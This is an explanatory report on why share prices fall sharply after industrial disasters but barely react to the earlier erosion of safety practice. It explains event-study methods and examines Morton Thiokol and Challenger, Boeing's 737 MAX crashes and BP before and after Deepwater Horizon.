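# Why markets punish industrial accidents but not the erosion of safety practices that precedes them

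## What it means for a market to punish a firm, and how it is measured

A market penalty is a loss of share value, customers, insurance or cheap finance that a firm suffers because of news about its safety. It comes from people who separately decide to pay less for the firm's shares or do less business with it, not from a court or regulator. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) notes that many scholars have suggested the threat of such a penalty can complement government regulation, since a firm that fears it has a reason to meet safety standards and prevent accidents. This argument matters for any hazardous industry, including AI development, and is strongest if the penalty arrives while the firm can still change course.

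Share prices often fall only after an accident, even when the problems behind it began earlier. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, and by the close of trading shares of Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had fallen 11.86%. Thiokol and NASA had known for at least a year that the booster seals had problems in the cold. Yet the day before the launch, a financial newsletter reported that analysts at the brokerage Kidder Peabody were "quite bullish" on the company. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reports no obvious concern about Thiokol in the financial press of the time. Share prices also fell sharply after the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, and in both cases problems had been building beforehand.

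In this report, "erosion of safety practice" means that build-up before an accident, a lasting weakening of the checks, maintenance, margins or promises that keep accidents unlikely. A single skipped inspection does not count, but a decision to inspect half as often does, and so does a habit of signing off a fault because the last few flights landed safely with it.

### Who imposes the penalty

Shareholders can act first, because selling takes seconds. If more of them want to sell than others want to buy, the share price falls until buyers appear, and the firm then raises less money from each new share it issues. Customers cancel orders or give their next contract to another firm. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking Corporate Reputations* that firms lost customers faster after unexpected data breaches, and that their equity and brands lost value. Lenders ask for higher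 interest or stricter terms. Insurers may raise premiums and, as Capelle-Blancard and Laguna point out, may also demand tighter safety standards, which gives them unusually direct influence over what happens inside a plant.

The share price also reflects what customers, lenders and insurers do. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price falls as soon as investors expect customers to leave or premiums to rise, possibly months before anyone has left. Researchers use share prices to measure the penalty mainly because a price exists for every trading day and combines everything investors expect into one number. That number includes investors' mistakes, so if they wrongly assume that customers will stay, the fall in price understates the damage.

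Measuring punishment by share price also leaves out firms without traded shares. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna started with about 200 explosions, mostly at chemical plants, and had to drop two-thirds because no publicly traded company was involved.

### The event study

An event study measures how much a share's return differs from its expected return around the date of a piece of news. The return is the percentage gain or loss on the share over a given period, here one day. A share may fall 5% on the day of an explosion because of the explosion or because all shares fell that day, and the method tries to separate the two. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account.

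The researcher begins by setting the event date. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, define it as the day the market first learns of the event, and advise keeping the window around it as short as possible. The window usually includes the next day too, because some news comes out after trading closes.

Then comes the estimation period, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. MacKinlay's worked case uses 250 trading days; Capelle-Blancard and Laguna used the days from 190 to 10 before each explosion. The event itself normally stays outside this period, since otherwise the accident would distort the picture of what a normal day looks like. Over the estimation period the researcher fits a straight line to the daily returns:

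R = a + b·Rm + error

R is the return on the share, and Rm is the return on the whole market, usually measured by a broad index. a is the share's average return on a day when the market return is zero, and b measures how strongly the share moves with the market. The errors are the daily movements that the line does not predict, and their standard deviation, σ, measures the share's normal daily variation.

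With a and b in hand, the researcher goes to the event window and computes the abnormal return for each day:

AR = R − (a + b·Rm)

The term in brackets is the expected return, given what the market did that day. The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. If the daily errors are independent, their sum over L days has a standard deviation of σ√L. The researcher divides the CAR by this figure to test whether it is unusually large for that share. If nothing unusual had happened, the ratio would fall outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty, so by convention a ratio beyond those limits is significant at the 5% level.

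Suppose a hypothetical chemical company is worth $10 billion, with a = 0.02%, b = 1.2 and σ = 1.5%. One of its plants explodes on a Tuesday morning.

| Day | Market return | Share return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −0.50% | −5.00% | 0.02 + 1.2 × (−0.50) = −0.58% | −4.42% |
| Wednesday | +1.00% | 0.00% | 0.02 + 1.2 × 1.00 = +1.22% | −1.22% |

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is −5.64%, or a loss of $564 million. Wednesday's abnormal return was negative even though the share price did not move, because a share of this kind would have been expected to rise with the market. Normal variation over two days is 1.5% × √2, or 2.12%. Dividing −5.64 by 2.12 gives −2.66, which is statistically significant. Wednesday's abnormal return alone would not be significant.

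Morton Thiokol's fall of 11.86% easily passes a cruder version of this test, which doesn't adjust for the market. Maloney and Mulherin compared the fall with the share's daily returns over the previous three months, which averaged 0.21% with a standard deviation of 1.86%, and found that it was 6.49 standard deviations below the average.

Single cases are rarely that clear. About three-quarters of the 64 explosions that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied came with negative abnormal returns, but by their detailed count only ten of the losses were individually significant (their introduction says a quarter were). An insignificant result does not show that the accident cost shareholders nothing, because the share price may be too volatile for the test to detect a loss. MacKinlay calculates that if the abnormal return on a single share has a standard deviation of 2%, the test will detect a true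 abnormal fall of 1% only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. If 50 firms suffer the same fall, the test detects it 94% of the time. Researchers therefore pool many accidents and report the average. Lawyers in fraud cases usually cannot, because they are studying one company, and *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, discusses the resulting problems of low power, other news on the same day and bias.

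### Direct cost and reputational loss

The $564 million in the example is the whole fall in the firm's value. Part of it reflects the direct cost of the explosion, which consists of repairs, lost output, compensation and fines. If investors expect that cost to be $200 million after insurance, the remaining $364 million is the reputational loss, the part of the fall that direct costs do not explain.

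Capelle-Blancard and Laguna note that insurance covers most of the damage to a firm's buildings and inventory, and most of its losses from interrupted business. They therefore expect its share value to fall mainly because of costs that are hard to insure, such as liability for injuries and environmental penalties, and because investors and others now think the firm is riskier than they had thought.

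In accounting fraud, where the legal bill is easier to establish, the rest of the firm's loss can be much larger than that bill. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed 585 firms that the US securities regulator had pursued for misstating their finances. They define the reputational penalty as the expected loss in the present value of future cash flows from lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs, and estimate it at more than 7.5 times the legal and regulatory penalties combined. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* puts the reputational loss in British cases at nearly nine times the fine, but only where the misconduct harmed customers or investors. These ratios describe financial wrongdoing, and there is no reason to assume they apply to explosions and crashes.

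Maloney and Mulherin attempted the same division for Morton Thiokol, which lost about $200 million in share value on the day of the crash. They count $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, and about $40 million in profit that the firm gave up on repair work, for a direct cost of roughly $57 million. The largest item by far is $150 million in lost profit on a $1.5 billion contract for the next generation of boosters, for which Thiokol stopped bidding. The total is remarkably close to the fall in value, but the match may be closer than the method justifies. Maloney and Mulherin assumed a profit rate of 10%, did not discount the later losses, and chose the items in hindsight.

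For any accident, the subtraction can misclassify losses, because it counts everything the researcher leaves out of direct cost as reputational loss, including any compensation above the estimate. It also counts the expected cost of stricter regulation this way, even if no customer or lender has lost trust in the firm.

### Three senses of "observable"

People who ask why markets ignored a danger often say it was there for all to see. They may mean that an outsider who knew where to look could find the information in public records, that investors had noticed it, or that the share price reflected it. A historian can check archives and inspection reports for what was public, and analysts' notes and the financial press for what investors noticed. An event study tests only whether the share price reflected the information.

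Information about a safety problem can leave a company without reaching investors. Three months before the Challenger launch, Thiokol described its seal problem to a meeting of automotive engineers and asked for help. Maloney and Mulherin still judge that the problem was "not public information in the normal sense", and they found no sign that analysts had picked it up. Even when investors do notice a weakness, the share price may not move, because they think the weakness is trivial or accounted for it long ago.

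A share price can even reflect the cause of an accident before that cause is publicly known. Thiokol's shares fell much further than those of the other main shuttle contractors on the day of the crash, two weeks before the physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that the seals stiffened in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin could not identify who had brought that knowledge to the market.

When a price does not move, an event study cannot show why. Perhaps nobody outside the firm knew, or investors knew and did not care, or the price had already fallen to the right level. The explanation may also lie in the method itself.

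### The problem of events without a date

An explosion has a date. A maintenance programme that gets a little thinner every quarter has none, and the event study needs one.

Suppose the invented chemical company never has its explosion, but investors gradually notice its safety practices slipping and take the same 5.64% off its value, spread evenly over a year of 250 trading days. That is about 0.02% a day, in a share whose daily return normally differs from its expected return by 1.5%. Over the year, normal variation is 1.5 × √250, or 23.7%, so the ratio of the CAR to normal variation is −0.24. The CAR would have to reach about −46% to be statistically significant. If a researcher used that year as the estimation period for a later event, the decline would be included in a, the share's normal drift, and would not count as an abnormal return.

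*Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) shows the same effect for samples of many firms. When a 10% loss falls on a single known day, a test on six shares detects it every time. When the same loss is spread over six months, a test on 200 shares detects it only 65% of the time. These figures are rough and assume an average share, with a daily standard deviation of 5.3%. Large companies' shares are less volatile, and the least volatile tenth of firms in the data averaged 1.4%. Even for one of those firms, six months of normal variation comes to nearly 16% by the same square-root rule, well above the 10% loss.

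A second difficulty with long windows is that errors in b matter more. The expected return on an ordinary day is only about 0.05%, so getting b wrong hardly changes a one-day result. Over a year the expected return is 12 or 13%, and an error of 0.5 in b shifts the result by about six percentage points, as much as the whole loss in the example. Kothari and Warner call risk adjustment the "Achilles heel" of long-horizon studies.

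MacKinlay describes a close parallel in studies of new regulation, which politicians debate for months while prices gradually adjust. Schipper and Thompson tried to avoid this problem in a study of merger rules by identifying the days on which a rule became more likely to pass. They found largely insignificant effects, and could not tell whether the rules had no effect on firms or the dates were too imprecise to reveal one.

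Markets may therefore seem not to react before disasters partly because of how reactions are measured. It is hard to say how much the method contributes, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The bullish report on Thiokol did not depend on a statistical test, and neither would an insurer's decision to renew a policy at the old premium.

Researchers usually study the erosion of safety practices through dated events, such as a fine for a safety violation, a critical inspection report, or a firm's announcement that it has withdrawn a commitment. If an event study finds that many firms' share prices stay flat on such days, that is evidence that investors did not react, but only to that day's news. Most erosion is never announced, and when investors partly expected the news, the price responds only to the part that surprised them.

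## Challenger, the 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon: the warnings and the share prices

Before each of the three disasters, someone had warned that safety was slipping, but some warnings were much more public than others. Investors had heard almost nothing about Morton Thiokol's seals. Boeing's first 737 MAX crash had already exposed the defect behind the second. The US government had announced its findings about BP in a press release, along with a record fine. If investors failed to react only because they didn't know about the problems, BP's shares should have fallen before the blowout, and Boeing's should have stayed down after the first crash.

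### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to stop hot gas from leaking out. In the cold the rubber lost its resilience and sealed less well. NASA staff raised concerns about the seals as early as 1982. In July 1985 a NASA analyst, Richard Cook, wrote a memo about seal problems on earlier flights, and testimony after the accident indicated that the warning applied especially to launches in cold weather. The New York Times later reported that NASA had discounted the memo because Cook was inexperienced. Thiokol made its appeal to the automotive engineers that October. Maloney and Mulherin recount that on the morning of the launch, Thiokol's own engineers in Utah recommended postponing it because of the weather.

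Safety eroded as NASA and Thiokol came to accept a fault they had already noticed and kept launching, a pattern that the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalization of deviance. NASA was also Thiokol's customer, and it kept buying the boosters even though it knew of the fault. At least one party that could have imposed a market penalty therefore had the information and did not act on it.

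Even insiders had incomplete information. The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the accident, concluded that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed a correlation between O-ring damage and low temperature. Someone who knew that cold weakened the seals still might not have expected a disaster because, as Maloney and Mulherin point out, Florida is not usually that cold.

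Thiokol's shares were rising in the meantime. They returned an average of 0.21% a day over the three months before the accident, which adds up to about 13% over 63 trading days. The same calculation gives about 9% for Martin Marietta, which made the shuttle's external fuel tank, and about 4% each for Lockheed and Rockwell, the other two main contractors.

Maloney and Mulherin also examined the days of earlier shuttle launches, when an investor who knew about the seals would have had most reason to sell. They found no abnormal price movement or trading volume in Thiokol's shares on those days. They also found no unusual short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

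This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose investors had known about the seals, had estimated a one-in-fifty chance of losing a shuttle on each launch, and had expected the share price to fall 12% if that happened. The right discount before each launch would have been 0.24%, about an eighth of the share's normal daily variation and too small for any statistical test to detect. A short seller would also have had little to gain, because a one-in-fifty chance of making 12% hardly covers the cost of the trade. The lack of coverage in the financial press is better evidence that investors did not know.

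Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. By 11:52 sell orders for Thiokol so exceeded buy orders that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the stock. Trading continued in the other three contractors, whose shares all fell sharply within half an hour and then recovered more than half of the loss by the close.

| Company | Part in the shuttle programme | Share of sales from NASA | Early fall | Return on the day |
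|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.23% | Trading halted; about −6% on resuming | −11.86% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.53% | −5.05% | −2.14% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 10.95% | −8.51% | −3.25% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.86% | −6.12% | −2.48% |

Thiokol's share price kept falling for the rest of the day, while the Dow Jones index rose 1.13%. Investors traded about 1.74 million Thiokol shares, compared with the usual 100,000.

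Thiokol's shares would have fallen even if nobody had blamed it, because a delay to the shuttle programme would hurt all four firms and Thiokol depended on NASA the most. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the prospect of a delay alone would have lowered its share price by about 4.5%. The remaining drop of a little over seven percentage points, or roughly $124 million of the $200 million fall, apparently came from investors' suspicion of the boosters. The full $200 million was close to what the accident later cost the firm, by Maloney and Mulherin's count.

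It remains unclear how investors singled out the right company so quickly. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by Thiokol's senior insiders that day, although engineers and junior managers did not have to report their trades. Anyone with inside knowledge had little to gain from it, since all those who sold Thiokol shares between the accident and the trading halt avoided a combined loss of only $113,575.

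Perhaps investors needed no inside knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Space Industry Goes Into 'State of Shock'*, a report on the day of the accident, mentions speculation that a booster malfunction had caused the explosion. The New York Times raised a different possibility the next morning, a leak from the fuel tank. A blind guess among four companies would be right one time in four, and Thiokol's greater dependence on NASA would have made its shares fall furthest anyway. One correct guess is weak evidence that investors knew something the public did not, though the size of Thiokol's fall is harder to attribute to luck.

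Investors had little reason to fear lawsuits. Wall Street analysts told the Los Angeles Times that NASA indemnified the manufacturers against liability for accidents in flight. Thiokol did later contribute to settlements with the astronauts' families, but its main risk was losing future work. In June 1986, 250 members of Congress urged NASA to find a second supplier of boosters, and two years later Thiokol dropped out of the bidding for the next generation of boosters.

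Many professional analysts missed this even after the accident. Analysts at Prudential-Bache and several other brokerages thought Thiokol's share price had fallen too far, and the Value Line investment survey called the accident "only a moderate setback". Two months after the launch, Thiokol's shares had still not recovered, while those of the other three contractors had matched or beaten the market.

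Thiokol's case therefore fits the simplest explanation of why markets punish companies only after an accident. Investors knew almost nothing about the seals before the launch, and they reacted within minutes of the accident. This does not explain why NASA, which knew about the problem, kept buying Thiokol's rocket motors.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with flight-control software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling, so one faulty reading could activate it.

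A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put the MAX programme under pressure, and that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about MCAS and withheld information about it. The committee also criticised the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. Investors could have known about the rivalry with Airbus and the delegation, but they had no obvious way of knowing what Boeing and the FAA had missed.

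On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators blamed a fault in one sensor and an automatic feature that kept pointing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Anyone who followed the investigation, not just insiders, now knew about this danger and knew that airlines were still flying the new model.

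Boeing's shares fell on the day of the first 737 MAX crash. *Volatility Analysis of Boeing and the 737 Max Crashes*, an undergraduate paper by Fitzmaurice and McSorley, found that this fall was somewhat larger than the 5.33% drop on the first trading day after the second crash. It also found that the shares' volatility returned to its average within two days, and it describes a quick rebound in their price.

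After the Lion Air crash, international orders for Boeing's commercial jets continued to climb, according to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state. The company had a backlog of 5,900 aircraft worth $412 billion and had won three military contracts worth more than $18 billion in total. By Friday 8 March 2019, its shares had risen more than 30% since the start of the year. The following week's falls imply that they closed that Friday at about $422, which would put the price at the end of 2018 below $325.

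So Boeing's shares had very probably more than recovered their Lion Air losses before the second crash. The direct evidence for a quick recovery comes from the student paper. The 2019 gain alone would not prove it, because share prices in general had dropped steeply in the last weeks of 2018. But a company whose shares rise by nearly a third in ten weeks is under little pressure from its shareholders to ground its best-selling plane.

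Investors may still have given the Lion Air crash some weight, since without it the new contracts and orders might have pushed the price even higher. But any lasting discount is hard to measure over more than four months, because the result depends heavily on b, the share's sensitivity to the market. Fitzmaurice and McSorley put b at 1.13 using ten years of monthly data and at 1.48 using daily data from the months around the crashes. If the market rises 10%, Boeing's expected return differs by 3.5 percentage points between the two estimates.

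On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. Boeing's shares fell more than 13% at one point on Monday before closing 5.3% down. On Tuesday they lost another 6.1% and closed at $375.41. The two-day fall of 11% was the largest in almost a decade and removed nearly $27 billion from the company's value, as Katz, Jasper and Johnsson reported in *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade* (2019).

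Monday's loss was no larger than the one on the day of the Lion Air crash, but regulators and airlines responded differently this time. The plane had stayed in service after Lion Air. Now China, Australia, Singapore, India and the European Union suspended it within two days, while Boeing and the FAA were still expressing confidence in it. Katz and colleagues quote an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who called the suspensions "almost a rebellion against the FAA".

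The groundings make the fall in Boeing's shares hard to interpret. It may partly reflect a worse opinion of Boeing's safety practices, but it must also reflect the cost of having built planes that airlines could not fly, which would have hurt the shares even if investors' opinion of the company had not changed. Investors learned little about the defect itself, because the Lion Air investigation had already identified it. Late on Monday Boeing and the FAA were able to announce a fix that would make MCAS compare two sensors, activate fewer times and push the nose down with less force.

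Customers had little room to punish Boeing. Fitzmaurice and McSorley note that only two companies make large airliners, and that an airline switching to the nearest Airbus model would have waited at least three years. Airlines also prepay up to 30% of the price of their orders. They were therefore more likely to revise an order than cancel it, and while the MAX was still grounded, the parent company of British Airways agreed to take 200 of them at a discount. When the groundings began, analysts at the brokerage Canaccord Genuity thought the plane would be back in six to eight weeks at best, but the FAA did not clear it until November 2020.

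### BP's refineries

The US government publicly warned BP over more than four years. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, the third largest in the United States, killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people. That September BP settled with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The company agreed to pay $21 million, bring in an independent auditor and correct the hazards by September 2009.

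More bad news followed. Corroded BP pipelines leaked oil in Alaska in 2006. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* lists the rest of the record at the refineries:

- In January 2007 an independent panel, whose findings became known as the Baker Report, identified systemic problems of process safety at BP's US refineries. Process safety means the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls.
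- In March 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, traced the Texas City explosion to deficiencies "at all levels of the BP Corporation".
- Between July 2006 and October 2008 four more workers died at Texas City in separate incidents, one of them when the top blew off a pressure vessel.

BP said it had invested more than $1 billion in safety at Texas City. But Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine for Safety Violations* (2009) quotes Dean McDaniel, an OSHA regional administrator, as saying that BP took multiple steps in the first three years, "but later their commitment waned". McDaniel publicly described this erosion of safety practice almost six months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

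On 30 October 2009, after a six-month inspection, the US Department of Labor proposed penalties of $87.43 million against BP. It was the largest fine in OSHA's history, exceeding a record BP had itself set in 2005. Of the total, $56.7 million was for 270 hazards that BP had left uncorrected, at $7,000 a day for 30 days each. Another $30.7 million was for 439 new violations that OSHA classed as wilful, meaning that the employer knew of a violation and showed disregard for the law or plain indifference to its workers' safety. Hilda Solis, the Secretary of Labor, said that the violations "could lead to another catastrophe".

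BP contested the fine and said that it had honoured the 2005 agreement. OSHA had counted 29 of the uncorrected hazards twice because of a clerical error, and BP eventually paid $50.6 million for the rest. Even so, investors had an unusually clear official answer to the question of whether BP ran its American refineries safely.

BP's share price hardly moved relative to the market. The shares fell 2.4% to 572.3 pence, according to BBC News' *BP fined $87m for Texas explosion*, but the FTSE 100, the main index of London shares, lost 1.8% on the same day. Wright (2009), in *FTSE slides; posts first monthly fall since June*, reported that weak commodity prices were hurting oil and mining companies in particular. If BP normally moved one for one with the index, its abnormal return was about −0.6%. Adjusting for the general weakness of oil shares would shrink that further, perhaps to nothing.

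BP's shares did not start to decline afterwards either. One of its directors sold New York-traded shares at about $59.50 on 17 November 2009, 18 days after the fine (BP, 2009). On 20 April 2010, a few hours before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the shares closed at $60.48.

The $87.43 million fine was far too small to affect BP's share price directly, since it was only about 0.04% of the company's value of roughly $200 billion. The price would have fallen noticeably only if investors had taken the fine as a sign that something much more expensive had become more likely. Even a higher risk of another explosion like the one at Texas City in 2005 might not have been enough. BP had paid more than $2 billion, or about 1% of its value, to settle civil lawsuits over that explosion. If the fine had persuaded investors that the chance of a repeat had risen by ten percentage points, the expected cost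 would have been 0.1% of BP's value, too little to distinguish from a normal day's price changes. A higher risk of a disaster costing tens of billions could have lowered the price noticeably, but OSHA had found nothing to suggest one.

Some of the public record also took work to assemble. The Center for Public Integrity's *BP to pay record fine, spend $500M to upgrade Texas refinery* mentions an analysis the centre made in May 2010, when the well in the Gulf was already leaking. The analysis found that two BP refineries accounted for 97% of what OSHA classified as the worst worker safety violations.

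### The Gulf of Mexico

The OSHA fine was a poor warning about the Deepwater Horizon, because refining and offshore drilling are different operations with different hazards. The Minerals Management Service, not OSHA, regulated offshore safety, and the rig belonged to another company, Transocean, which was drilling for BP. Investors could have learned a good deal from OSHA's citations about pressure-relief systems in Texas, but nothing about how BP sealed its wells.

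Any connection is through BP's management. The Chemical Safety Board had blamed all levels of the corporation, and OSHA's acting head, Jordan Barab, spoke of "serious systemic safety problems within the corporation" when the agency announced the fine. An investor could reasonably have inferred that a company that neglected agreed repairs in one division might cut corners in another. But that would have been a guess about how BP was run, and much weaker than evidence about a particular well.

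There were fewer warning signs about drilling. *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010) cites a Wall Street Journal article about a letter in which BP had opposed additional regulation by the Minerals Management Service and argued that the existing voluntary system was adequate. The letter shows that BP did not want stricter rules, but it does not show whether BP's offshore practices were getting worse.

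The Deepwater Horizon exploded at about 10 p.m. on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people. BP's shares barely reacted at first. *How Much Did The Gulf Oil Spill Actually Cost British Petroleum Shareholders?* (Boudreaux, Rao and colleagues, 2013) estimates the abnormal return on the next trading day at −0.4% or −0.9%, depending on the model. After three days the cumulative loss was still only 2% to 3%, although the rig had by then burned for a day and a half and sunk.

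The steep falls came later, as BP's likely bill grew. The Coast Guard raised its estimate of the leak from about 1,000 barrels a day to about 5,000. Attempts to close off the source failed, the authorities declared it a spill of national significance, and President Obama said that BP would be responsible for the clean-up costs. BP's abnormal return was −8.2% on 29 April and −12.1% on 1 June. This timing suggests that investors were mainly adding up what BP would have to pay. By 21 April, they could already infer as much about safety on the rig from the explosion and the deaths as they could a week later.

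Estimates of the total loss vary widely, partly because they cover different periods:

| Source | Period | BP's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna and Capelle-Blancard | One week | About 6%, abnormal |
| Laguna and Capelle-Blancard | 20 to 30 April 2010 | 12%, or about $25 billion, without adjusting for the market |
| Boudreaux and colleagues | 20 April to 7 June 2010 | 38% to 41%, abnormal |
| Boudreaux and colleagues | 20 April 2010 to 5 April 2011 | 32.6%, abnormal |

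The two estimates of BP's loss differ even for April. The daily figures from Boudreaux and colleagues add up to an abnormal loss of about 13% by 30 April. That is roughly double the weekly figure from Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, who found that the largest drop came after 28 April. The windows differ slightly, and Laguna and Capelle-Blancard compared BP with the FTSE 100, while Boudreaux and colleagues used an index of American oil and gas shares.

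There are also two objections to the figure of 38% to 41%. Boudreaux and colleagues highlighted the 34 trading days to 7 June because the damage was concentrated there, which makes the loss look as large as possible. They also estimated BP's normal behaviour from January 2008 onwards, a period that includes the worst of the financial crisis. Even allowing for both objections, the loss was unusually large. BP's daily abnormal returns over those 34 days had a standard deviation of 3.1%, or 18% for the whole window by the square-root rule. A loss of 38% is 2.1 times that, and the ratio would be higher with a standard deviation taken from calmer months.

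BP's New York share price reached its low of $27.32 on 25 June, 55% below its close on the day of the explosion, which cut the company's market value by more than $100 billion. The shares soon recovered some of that loss, and one calculation from changes in market value puts the net loss at about $61 billion by the time engineers had sealed the leak. Two years after the spill, the shares were mostly trading in the mid to high $40s, still well below their earlier price of about $60.

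*Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) estimates the accident's effect on BP over a longer period, using data from 2007 to 2017 and a method called synthetic control. This method uses a weighted combination of other companies that closely tracked BP before the accident to estimate how BP would have fared without it. The estimated effect is the difference between BP and that combination after the accident.

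McGuire and colleagues compared BP's reputation, as measured by the polling company YouGov, and its stock returns with a synthetic control. *Penalties for industrial accidents* reports that BP's reputation fell by about 50% relative to the control and stayed down until the end of 2017. The share price dropped sharply in the first two months, but the paper found no statistically significant decline in returns over one to two years or over two to seven years.

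This result is easy to overstate, because a share that loses a third of its value and then moves with the market has normal returns from then on, even though its owners remain a third poorer than they would have been. Real losses are also harder to detect over long periods. If a share's yearly variation is nearly 24%, like that of the invented chemical company, even the 32.6% loss that Boudreaux and colleagues found after a year would not be statistically significant. McGuire and colleagues can fairly claim to have detected no lasting penalty on BP's shares, though they did detect lasting damage to its reputation. The two results are compatible, because a bad public reputation may cost an oil company little if it can still sell the same oil.

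They also found no damage to the reputation or returns of other oil and gas companies. But for the months of the spill, the calculation that gave a loss of $61 billion for BP also gave losses of $17 billion for BP's partners and $13 billion for the drilling industry.

### Comparing the warnings

The BP refineries are the clearest example of official news that a firm's safety practices were eroding, and BP's shares moved roughly with the market on the day of the fine. Few people outside the two organisations concerned knew of Thiokol's warnings. Boeing's warning was public, but it was an accident that had already killed 189 people, so the rise in Boeing's shares over the following months is better evidence of how investors treat a first disaster than of how they treat slow decline.

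One quiet day in BP's shares is weak evidence. If the normal daily variation was 1.5%, only an abnormal loss of about 3%, or around $6 billion for BP, would have stood out. The price rises at Thiokol and Boeing are weak evidence for a different reason, because they are not adjusted for movements in the rest of the market.

People also remember these three companies because disaster followed. If investors had punished another firm early and its managers had fixed the problem, no accident would have followed and there would be little reason to write the firm's history. The cases therefore show that markets can fail to punish companies despite serious warnings, but not how often this happens.

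| Case | Warning | Who could see it | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger (Morton Thiokol), January 1986 | Concern about the O-rings from 1982; engineers' advice on launch morning to postpone | NASA and Thiokol; engineers at one industry meeting; no sign that analysts knew | Up about 13% in three months; no unusual movement on earlier launch days | −11.86% on the day, against −2% to −3% for the other contractors; no recovery within two months |
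| 737 MAX (Boeing), March 2019 | Lion Air crash of October 2018, which exposed the danger of MCAS | Before Lion Air, Boeing and to some extent the FAA; afterwards, anyone following the investigation | A fall of more than 5% after Lion Air and a quick rebound; up more than 30% in 2019 by 8 March | −11% in two days, or nearly $27 billion |
| Deepwater Horizon (BP), April 2010 | At US refineries: the Texas City explosion, two critical reports and a record fine. On offshore drilling: little | Refineries: anyone. Drilling: mostly insiders | −2.4% on the day of the fine, against −1.8% for the FTSE 100; $59.50 in November 2009 and $60.48 just before the blowout | Abnormal loss of about 6% in a week and 38% to 41% by 7 June; no significant loss of returns detected over one to seven years |

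## The view that share prices already count the risk correctly

The weak market reaction before the three disasters may need no special explanation. In an efficient market, share prices already reflect what investors know. They should barely move on news that an unlikely accident has become somewhat more likely, but fall steeply once it happens, because a small chance has become a certainty. On this view, BP's shares behaved normally when they hardly moved on the day of the record fine and then lost a third or more of their value after the blowout.

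### What lost safety should cost

Suppose that erosion raises the yearly probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁, that the accident would cost shareholders L, and that the weaker practices save the firm S a year. If investors expect this to last n years, the firm's value should change by

n × [S − (p₁ − p₀) × L]

The table shows how an efficient share price should change for a firm worth $100 billion when the probability of an accident that would cost its shareholders $40 billion rises from 0.5% to 1.5% a year. The first case assumes no savings, and the second assumes savings of $0.5 billion a year.

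| News | Calculation | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| One year of erosion, no savings | −1% × $40 billion | −$0.4 billion, or −0.4% |
| Ten years of erosion, no savings | 10 × −$0.4 billion | −$4 billion, or −4% |
| One year of erosion, with savings | $0.5 billion − $0.4 billion | +$0.1 billion, or +0.1% |
| Ten years of erosion, with savings | 10 × $0.1 billion | +$1 billion, or +1% |
| The accident | −$40 billion, less the small part already in the price | About −40% |

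A discount of 0.4% is the right size, even though an accident would cut the firm's value by 40%. Among 1,000 firms like this one, erosion would cause ten extra accidents a year, costing $400 billion in all, or 0.4% of the firms' combined value. Investors who own many companies can reason from such averages because an accident at one firm barely affects their other holdings.

The ten-year figure does not include discounting, which gives less weight to money the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the loss falls from 4% to about 2.7%, and it would be only 5% even if the erosion lasted forever.

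A fall of 0.4% would be lost in a share's normal daily variation. A one-day fall of 4% would stand out, but it would happen only if investors learned everything that day and expected the erosion to last ten years. They usually learn much less from a fine or an inspection report. Even a price movement too small to measure can reflect a serious change of opinion. If BP's record fine caused the abnormal return of about −0.6% on the day of the fine, investors raised their estimate of the chance of a 40% loss by about 1.5 percentage points.

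The best evidence that investors can price accident risk correctly comes from their reactions after accidents. Thiokol's one-day loss in market value was close to what the Challenger disaster later cost the company. In *The market's reaction to unexpected, catastrophic events*, Humphrey, Carter and Simkins (2016) found abnormal returns in oil and gas shares on most dates with important news about the Gulf spill, and found that investors distinguished between companies. They interpreted this as support for rational pricing. It shows that investors can assess news about a disaster that has already happened, but not that they had correctly valued a 1% chance of it beforehand, which is harder to test.

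### When cutting safety raises the share price

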